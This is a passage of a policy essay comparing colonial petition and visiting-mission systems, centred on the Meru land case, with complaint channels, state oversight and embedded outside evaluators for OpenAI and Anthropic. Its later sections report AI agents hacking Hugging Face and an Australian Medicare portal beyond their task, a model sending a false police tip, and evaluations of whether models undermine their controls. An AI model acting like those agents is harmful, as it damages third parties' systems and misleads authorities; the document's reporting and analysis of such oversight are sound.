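The government did change the way it ruled the Meru. Their chief, Sante, who had reluctantly accepted the land plan, resigned late in 1952. The district administration then set up a committee to write a new constitution and let the Citizens' Union nominate sixteen of its eighteen members. The committee met sixteen times between February and May 1953. The new constitution replaced rule by a chief with a council of 49 members, created separate magistrates, and had all male taxpayers elect the chief by secret ballot. In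 the election on 25 July, Sylvanus Kaaya beat Raphael Mbise by 1,164 votes to 1,007.

This was a real change of policy, but it did not address the subject of the petition. The observer understood it as an attempt to calm a bitter population and asked whether the Meru regarded the constitution as adequate compensation for the farms; the answer in the letter was no. It is also unclear how much the UN influenced the change. The eviction had caused the bitterness, and a government facing a hostile tribe and a chief's resignation might have offered reforms without any debate in New York. The debates probably added to the pressure, and they kept the Citizens' Union active as the body Britain had to deal with.

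The case had a wider effect on political organisation, though the evidence for this is thinner. *The legacy of Japheti Kirillo and the Meru land case, politics*, an opinion article in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, says that the British deported most of the movement's leaders and that many Meru then joined a citizens' union founded by the neighbouring Chagga. Kawa, a Ugandan teaching site, says that Japhet toured Tanganyika to tell other communities about the evictions, which it misdates to 1947, and won support for the Tanganyika African Association. That association became Julius Nyerere's party in July 1954, and the encyclopedia entry *Tanganyika African National Union* lists Japhet among its seventeen founders. If these accounts are right, the petition failed to recover 5,800 acres but helped to build the party that took over the country seven years later. Nyerere's party had many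 other grievances to organise around, however, so these accounts don't justify giving the UN much of the credit.

### Could people contest their trustees?

The claim that these channels let peoples contest their trustees depends on five premises, one for each of the five questions about any channel of complaint. The League and the UN did not satisfy these premises equally well.

| Premise | League | United Nations |
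|---|---|---|
| 1. A complaint could reach somebody the trustee did not control | Inhabitants had to use the trustee's own office; mostly independent experts then read the petition | Yes, by direct post; but trustees held half the Council's votes |
| 2. The people affected could complain themselves, or choose who spoke for them | Inhabitants and outsiders, in writing and under their own names | Anyone in writing, even anonymously; the UN voted on who could speak |
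| 3. The supervisor could check the trustee's version of the facts | It had documents and the trustee's representative, but no official hearings or visits to the mandates | It could question some petitioners and visit every three years |
| 4. The supervisor's criticism could make the trustee act differently | It could advise a Council that needed unanimity | It could recommend and embarrass |
| 5. People could complain without suffering for it | No protection, and the trustee saw every name | No protection, though an anonymous letter could still reach the Council |

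How much we can conclude depends on what "contest" means. If it means forcing a government to explain itself in front of others, the first three premises matter most. The League met them only in part. The UN met them fairly well in the Meru case, except that it sent no one to look at the farms.

The fourth premise is essential if contesting a decision means having some prospect of stopping it, but it was usually false. Trustees made concessions where they were already inclined to, as New Zealand was in Samoa, whereas Britain was openly unwilling to move the ranchers.

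The fifth premise is hard to judge for either system, because people who were too frightened to petition left no petitions to count. Japhet told the Fourth Committee that in 1951 the district commissioner had arrested leaders of the Citizens' Union for discouraging people from preparing Kingori, and had released them when the Meru agreed to supply workers. They were punished for resisting the move, not for petitioning the UN. Japhet went home after speaking at the UN and carried on, but one man's safe return is weak evidence.

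### Pedersen and her critics

Susan Pedersen argues that the mandates system changed the international argument about empire more than it changed how trustees governed. She told the Toynbee Prize Foundation in an interview that she came to the subject through Hong Kong, which was an ordinary British colony, not a mandate. While researching child slavery there, she read the League's files alongside the Colonial Office's and found that the League was influencing British policy. Britain introduced legislation partly for propaganda and partly to keep the League from interfering. According to the interview's introduction, Britain may similarly have preferred an independent but pliable Iraq to more criticism in Geneva.

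Pedersen's evidence supports her conclusion about argument better than her conclusion that mandates were no better governed. To keep a study of fourteen territories manageable, she selected issues that had become controversial in Geneva. Those cases would reveal little about governors who quietly dropped bad policies to avoid defending them there. Her conclusion about government may well be right despite this gap.

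Other historians take a darker view of supervision. Mark Mazower argues in *No Enchanted Palace* (2009) that some of the people who shaped the League and the UN, including Smuts, expected international organisation to help preserve empire. In the Assembly's debate on the Meru, for example, a hearing that left the land with the ranchers became a point in Britain's favour. Uruguay's delegate said that under German rule the Meru had been hanged merely for complaining, whereas now they could speak freely before the United Nations. Lloyd said his government fully appreciated the remark.

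Meredith Terretta's work on the Cameroons supports a third view, that independence movements used petitions, hearings and visiting missions for their own purposes. The Meru Citizens' Union did something similar on a smaller scale.

These views conflict less than they seem to, since the same hearing could make the trustee look good and win support for its opponents. The trustees' behaviour suggests that they expected their opponents to benefit more. If supervision had mostly made trustees look good, they should have welcomed more of it, but every trustee opposed hearings in the 1920s, South Africa refused trusteeship altogether, and France fought over who could speak about the Cameroons. Britain and France did place their African mandates under the UN, so they must have thought supervision tolerable there, but they did not volunteer their other colonies for it.

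### What the colonies next door obtained

Most colonies had no visiting missions and, until the 1960s, no comparable right to petition the UN. If these channels sped up independence, trust territories should have become independent well before similar colonies nearby.

| Trust territory | End of trusteeship | Neighbouring colony | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Togoland | March 1957 | Gold Coast (British) | March 1957 |
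| French Cameroons | January 1960 | Gabon (French) | August 1960 |
| French Togoland | April 1960 | Dahomey, now Benin (French) | August 1960 |
| Somaliland (Italian) | July 1960 | Somaliland (British) | June 1960 |
| Tanganyika (British) | December 1961 | Kenya (British) | December 1963 |
| Ruanda-Urundi (Belgian) | July 1962 | Congo (Belgian) | June 1960 |
| New Guinea (Australian) | September 1975 | Papua (Australian) | September 1975 |

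Trust status was only weakly associated with earlier independence. The two French trust territories became independent a few months before their neighbours. Tanganyika did so two years before Kenya, but Kenya had a much larger settler population and had been through a war. The Belgian Congo, a colony, became independent two years before Ruanda-Urundi, a Belgian trust territory. The American-run Pacific islands had petitions and visiting missions throughout, yet were among the last to achieve self-government or independence.

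These pairs are not clean comparisons, because events in one territory affected the next. The Gold Coast's independence brought British Togoland's with it. A trust territory could also influence a neighbouring colony. In 1950 Italy had accepted a fixed date for the independence of its part of Somaliland, and after that Britain would have had trouble explaining why the Somalis across the border should wait much longer. The table may therefore hide some effect of trusteeship that spread to the neighbours, but it does rule out the simple story that people with the right to petition became independent years before people without it.

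Independence is also a poor measure of redress. For someone who had lost land or a relative, the useful comparison is with someone in an ordinary colony who had suffered the same loss. That person could still petition the governor or the Colonial Secretary, and could hope that a member of parliament such as Brockway would raise the case. The Meru had appealed to the Governor and the Colonial Secretary as well as to the UN. Trusteeship added a hearing, questions to Britain's delegates and a resolution expressing regret, but it did not get the Meru their farms back.

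### How much was due to the new majority?

The UN differed from the League in its members as well as its rules, so it is hard to tell what the rules alone achieved. In 1952 only four of the UN's 60 members were African, one of them South Africa. By the end of 1960 it had 26 African members.

The Charter and the Trusteeship Council's first rules opened the UN to petitioners before the new members joined. In 1947, when most of Africa was still under colonial rule, the Council accepted direct petitions, sent a mission to Samoa and heard Sylvanus Olympio. The later majority could change how petitioners were received. A single administering power could block a decision of the League Council, but in the Assembly it needed a third of the votes, which became harder to gather as newly independent states joined.

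In 1952, the draft resolution on returning the Meru land received 28 votes in favour, including those of Egypt, Ethiopia and Liberia, and 20 against. It needed 40 in favour for a two-thirds majority. If the 22 African states that had joined the UN by the end of 1960 had also voted for it, it would have passed with ten votes to spare, assuming its opponents gained no others.

The new majority also narrowed the gap between trust territories and colonies. In December 1960 the Assembly declared, by 89 votes to none with nine abstentions, that all colonial peoples had a right to independence. The Fourth Committee then made extensive use of petitions about ordinary colonies, as Scartozzi describes. People in those colonies obtained a version of the trust territories' channels because the UN's membership had changed. By then most of Africa was free.

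More votes alone would not have given the Meru their land, since Lloyd had already said Britain would ignore the stronger resolution. But he also said Britain did not want to defy the Assembly, and he was prepared to accept a critical text to avoid doing so. A two-thirds vote would have made Britain choose between the ranchers and the embarrassment of defying the Assembly, a choice it did not face in 1952.

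## Complaints against companies that say they develop AI for humanity

When the Meru petitioned the UN, they could cite a trusteeship agreement in which Britain had accepted duties towards the people of Tanganyika. Two leading AI companies have also written a promise to humanity into their founding documents. The mission of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The certificate of incorporation of Anthropic, which makes Claude, commits it to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

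A company's promise to develop AI for humanity may be only a stated purpose, which directors can choose whether to follow, or it may create a duty that somebody else can enforce. The comparison with mandates is an analogy with no legal force, so it does not determine which of these applies. The terms that two American states agreed with OpenAI in 2025 rest on charity law and do not mention the League or the UN.

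### Does anyone hold AI in trust?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. It then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the subsidiary, as a federal judge noted in the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Later it proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

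Two state attorneys general, whose duties include supervising charities, reviewed that plan. They were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter.

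The Foundation is close to a trustee in the ordinary legal sense. Its directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the mission and to the Foundation's "public beneficiaries" under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed with Bonta. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' profits, and a committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries under Delaware law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

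The Foundation controls one company and owns about 26 per cent of its stock, but it does not hold AI in trust. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up that control, although Bonta's office would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consented to a change of control.

Critics doubt that the nonprofit Foundation's control of the business means much. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* argues that with a 26 per cent stake the Foundation has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. This confuses ownership with voting power, because the Foundation appoints the directors through a special class of shares, whatever the size of its stake. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen made a better objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the Foundation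 had ever imposed its values on the business.

The membership of the two boards supports him. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' audit from October 2026, found that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the board of the company they supervise. The second of the two exceptions, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline in the memorandum.

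Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. They are trustees in name and in law, but the property they hold is the shares. According to the Harvard forum article, the company and sufficiently large groups of its stockholders can enforce the Trust, but the article mentions no such right for the people whom advanced AI is supposed to benefit.

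*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* adds that the company had not published the Trust's full terms and that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that the Trust is an experiment and that a large enough majority of stockholders needs some way to correct a bad design. That is sensible from the company's point of view, but it lets the people the Trust is supposed to restrain change it.

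Becoming a public benefit corporation does not give the public a right to sue. Under section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the company's public purpose. Section 367 allows only stockholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares, or a smaller holding in a listed company, to sue to make directors consider that purpose.

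OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar promises with different legal effects. The attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits and can enforce OpenAI's promise on behalf of humanity because a nonprofit controls the company. That role does not extend to Anthropic, which is not a nonprofit.

### Where a complaint can go

| Channel | Who can use it | Who decides | What the decision can compel |
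|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to an attorney general about a charity | Anyone | The attorney general, who need not act | Nothing, unless the attorney general goes to court |
| Lawsuit over a charitable trust | The attorney general, a trustee, a donor or someone with a special interest | A court | Whatever the court orders |
| Lawsuit over the purpose of a Delaware public benefit corporation | Stockholders with a large enough holding | A court | Directors must weigh the purpose against profit |
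| Complaint under the EU's AI Act | Anyone, or for some rules only companies that build on a model | A national authority or the European Commission | Fines and limits on sales |
| Appeal to Meta's Oversight Board | Users of Meta's platforms | The Board | Meta must restore or remove a post |

### The attorneys general

An attorney general has much more power over a company than the Trusteeship Council had over a trustee, because an attorney general can demand documents and ask a court for binding orders. Jennings and Bonta changed OpenAI's plans by threatening to go to court, and the memorandum gives Bonta's office continuing oversight. Senior members of the company must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. If the Foundation proposes a major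 change, the office can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense.

The memorandum applies only to its two parties and makes no provision for public complaints or hearings. Article 22 of the League Covenant made none either. Members of the public can still send Bonta's office a complaint about a charity, but the memorandum does not oblige OpenAI to respond. The UN's 1956 rules had faults, but they gave a trustee three months to answer a specific petition in writing.

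The officials who represent humanity also answer to only a small part of it. Delaware's attorney general is elected by a state of about a million people, and an Australian or a Nigerian has no vote there. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported that in September 2026 a political group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary for that office. The spending is relevant to whether a complaint reaches someone the company does not control, though it does not prove that the industry influenced any decision about OpenAI.

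The attorneys general of California and Delaware both acted against OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, after a serious incident in July. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September, and Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, also served one (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

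In November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company on behalf of the people of California, under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit does not seek to enforce the charitable mission, and Bonta could have brought much the same case against a company that had never claimed to work for humanity.

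Other states have also turned to ordinary law. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and the protection of children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop the company from advancing its most capable models (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). So far, the charitable purpose has mattered most when OpenAI needed the states not to object to a restructuring, but the states relied on laws that apply to any business when its agents did damage.

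### Who may sue over the mission

Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court let trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" sue as well. The court kept this limit to protect charities from "harassing litigation", chiefly by the general public. The limit is especially awkward when an organization's mission is to benefit everyone, because no ordinary beneficiary has a more special interest than any other.

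Elon Musk tried to get around the limit in two ways. He and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, asked Bonta for "relator status", which would have let them bring a case in the attorney general's name. Bonta's office refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk also sued in his own name as a donor who had given OpenAI about $38 million. In its motion to end the case, OpenAI (2025) argued that he had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

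Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026. She held that someone who creates a charitable trust by giving money to it can sue to enforce its terms, even if they gave through intermediaries, as Musk had. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she reasoned that many charitable trusts would otherwise lose a potential enforcer. She left it to the trial to decide whether Musk's gifts had created such a trust.

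No court has yet decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his trust claim as untimely, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk then announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported.

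One of the world's richest people could bring a claim about the mission to trial because he had funded it, while someone the mission is meant to benefit would have had to persuade an attorney general to act. Restricting lawsuits makes sense because otherwise any of eight billion people could sue a charity. But the League and the UN could accept complaints from almost anyone because petitions were not binding. American charity law restricts who can sue and lets officials ignore letters of complaint, and it has no intermediate procedure that entitles a beneficiary to a considered answer.

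### Campaigns and consultations over the restructuring

People without standing to sue still influenced the restructuring. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and others published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which asked the two attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. Page Hedley, a former employee, helped to organise it. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would remain in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general's offices.

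Ten days later OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta's office to defend its revised plan and "ensure an accurate record". The letter served the same purpose as a trustee's observations on a petition. Unlike most petitioners, the critics were free to keep publishing replies, and the attorneys general spent another five months negotiating. The campaign probably helped, but it had the backing of two officials who could have sued the company.

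OpenAI also ran its own consultation. It appointed a Nonprofit Commission, which met community groups in California and recommended how the nonprofit should use its money. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* credits those recommendations when it describes the Foundation's plans. The company chose the commissioners and asked them about philanthropy. Their task did not include deciding whether OpenAI should restructure, so anyone who objected to the restructuring was in the same position as the Palestinian Arabs in 1924, who could complain about how Britain carried out the mandate but not about its terms.

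NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, had subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the nonprofits, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought the papers to his home. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company had legitimate questions about who was funding groups that supported Musk's case. Subpoenas are lawful, and recipients can ask a judge to narrow them, which no one in French Cameroons could do about a police search. But a small organisation still has to pay a lawyer, and that expense may deter others from criticising the company.

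### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to a right of petition. Since August 2026, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the relevant national authority. Complainants do not have to be European or show that they suffered harm. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

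Fewer people have a formal right to complain about the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The European Commission supervises the providers of these models and can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives a formal right to complain about these providers only to companies that build their own AI systems on the models. Members of the public can still write to the Commission, but Article 89 gives them no right to have their letters treated as formal complaints.

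People also have fewer grounds for complaint than the Act's text suggests. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Until then, an applicant wrongly rejected by such a system cannot accuse its maker of breaking those duties, though other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection, may help.

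### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta created in 2020 for disputes about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, is the best-known complaints body that a technology company has built for itself. Users can go to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals. Meta pays for the Board through a separate trust, so that the company cannot simply cut the budget after a decision it dislikes. If the Board rules that a post should go back up, Meta must restore it unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must respond to publicly but may refuse.

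The Oversight Board offers the opposite kind of remedy from the UN system. The Meru, who petitioned the UN, got a new constitution but not their farms. A successful appellant at the Oversight Board gets the post back, though the rule that removed it may stay in force. Few appeals get that far. In its report for 2021, the Board counted more than a million appeals and 20 decisions.

An AI company could copy this approach for complaints from its customers, such as those about closed accounts. It would be harder to use for decisions about which AI models to build or how to test them, because there is no single act to reverse and a company is unlikely to let outsiders make binding decisions on such questions. It would also leave out people who have never used the product, and in two incidents in 2026 the people at risk were not complaining as customers.

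### A Medicare portal and a police tip line

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get into the non-public data of one Australian health agency, then hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages:

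| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
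| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

The government was slow too, since its warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. But OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, having had a record of the breach for 29 days without telling the victim. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, described the incident in a speech at the UN in late September and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

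In a second, smaller incident in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably did no direct harm. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

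None of the complaint channels could have worked during those months. Until September, a Medicare patient could not have written to Bonta, Brussels or OpenAI about the breach, because only OpenAI could have known that its agent was responsible. Someone questioned by police because of a false tip would have known about the questioning but not that an AI model had caused it. Colonial petitioners seldom had this problem. The Meru knew who had burned their huts, and Anne Langue knew that officials in the Cameroons had taken her goods.

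Hugging Face had the technical skill to notice the attack on it within days, and could protest at once. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face reported the attack. The Australian agency, by contrast, learned of its own breach only when OpenAI emailed it.

Even after disclosure, the complaint channels suit these cases poorly. An Australian is part of the humanity that Jennings represents, but would have to show how a breach with no known loss of personal data betrayed OpenAI's mission. Jennings could also decline to take up the matter. The Philadelphia police could not have asked her to represent them as beneficiaries of Anthropic, because Anthropic is not a nonprofit. The EU's Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers would have to determine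 whether the exemption covers an internal agent that reaches a live government website.

A duty to disclose would therefore have helped more than another place to send complaints. A 2025 California law moved in this direction by requiring large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, which must also accept such reports from the public. But the law's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably did not cover the Medicare breach or the tip. A better rule would require a company to notify the owner of an affected system within a few days of discovering an incident. That rule would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to notice the incident, a delay that monitoring and outside inspection would have to address.

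### Where the comparison with mandates breaks down

A trust territory had a defined population, which could vote on its future. Humanity has no comparable way to choose a spokesman, and its members want different things from AI. A patient may want a new medicine as soon as possible, while an illustrator may want companies to stop training models on her work. It was hard for petitioners to prove that they spoke for the Ewe or the Cameroons, and it would be impossible for anyone to prove that they speak for humanity. People can still claim that they were wronged, and a complaints body for AI would do better to start with those claims.

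Unlike the mandatory powers, AI companies were not given a mandate by anyone. South Africa's authority over South West Africa came from its mandate, so it could not keep the territory and drop the duties. OpenAI's founders wrote their own mission. Its assets carry conditions because donors gave money for that mission and the state recognised a charity, but its ability to build AI does not come from the mission. A competitor that had promised humanity nothing could build the same models with fewer duties, so strict enforcement of such promises may discourage new companies from making them.

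Trusteeship was also supposed to end, so Nyerere could judge Britain by its progress towards that end. OpenAI must report on its progress towards its mission, but no date or test determines when humanity would take over from the company, and it is unclear what taking over would mean. Critics therefore cannot ask how many years remain before that happens, though they can still ask whether the company has kept a particular promise, such as the one to put safety before profit.

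The last difference favours today's complainants, who have courts and legislatures that are independent of the company. Someone injured by an AI product can sue under ordinary law without mentioning the company's mission, and an elected government can regulate or prosecute a company. In Australia, Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents on the Medicare breach, and a minister tabled them in parliament two months after the breach became public. The incident has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

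These advantages are unevenly shared. California can take OpenAI to court, and Australia's prime minister can get OpenAI's chief executive to listen to a complaint. A small country that hosts no AI company and buys little from one also has courts and a parliament, but it may have no practical way to make a company in San Francisco obey them.

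## Outside inspection of AI companies compared with visiting missions

OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for about a month before it told Australia. An outsider with access to that record could have asked why it waited. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and since 2 August the European Commission has had legal power to examine the largest models.

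In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check its safety commitments and report incidents (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators the same access.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 describes the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same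 risks. It withholds customer data and legally privileged information. It also normally withholds details of its models' architecture, because METR works with other AI companies and could leak them by accident.

METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain agreed categories, and makes the final decision on what falls within them. METR may then state publicly what access it had.

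These terms are better than the earlier ones. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or cut any part of it, but it did neither.

METR's first long assessment followed on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen staff interviews. That comes to roughly 140 working days, compared with the 160 days that the four members of the 1957 mission to Tanganyika would have spent between them covering a whole country.

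### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with four organisations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
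- Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work and the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's promise.

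The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* support what he says about the promise. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides whether to grant further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it writes that its access is not "employee-like". However, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

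In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use. The UN gave trustees similar advance access to a mission's report.

### The European Commission's powers

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted these evaluators voluntarily, but the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the provider's consent under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can do so if the information it has requested does not settle whether the provider is obeying the Act, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

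So far, the Commission has moved towards using its powers by asking questions. By mid-October 2026 it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation could lead to an evaluation of a model, or the Commission might decide that documents are enough, a choice the League's Mandates Commission never had.

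| | Visiting mission | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors? | The Trusteeship Council, through four member states | Anthropic chooses the organisation | OpenAI chooses the organisations | The Commission |
| Who decides scope and timing? | The Council, which agreed the dates with the trustee | Anthropic and METR, by contract | OpenAI and each organisation, by contract | The Commission |
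| How long do they stay? | 4 to 40 days in a territory | 11 weeks for the first long assessment | 6 weeks for Transluce, 4 months for Apollo | Article 92 sets no length |
| Whom do they meet? | Officials and inhabitants | Staff | Some staff | The company's representatives |
| Who publishes? | The UN | METR, after any redactions | The organisations, after any redactions | Article 92 requires no public report |

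### Independence from the company

A trustee could influence when a mission came but did not pick its members. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An auditor with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

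The visiting missions had conflicts of interest too, since trustee states normally supplied half the members. But a trustee could not dismiss a member for an unwelcome report or refuse all later missions without breaking its obligations. Once any contract had expired, Anthropic could end METR's access and would be breaking only a promise.

METR has nevertheless been willing to contradict its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This is good evidence of METR's candour, but weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat an evaluator who called for it to withdraw a profitable model.

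Who pays the evaluators also matters. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the long assessment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce accepts none from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet.

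METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes what may be the closest thing to a visiting mission so far. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A UN mission similarly toured several territories in one region, which let its members compare their administrations. But the companies took part by choice and could decide which of their non-public information METR disclosed.

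### What inspectors can publish

A visiting mission's report included its evidence as well as its conclusions, and the trustee responded in writing rather than cutting passages. Embedded evaluators have to negotiate over which evidence they can publish. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

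For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the agreed categories in the October announcement. METR had started work two months before the announcement, so the assessment may have followed older terms. The next assessment will better show whether Anthropic's right to redact is limited to those categories.

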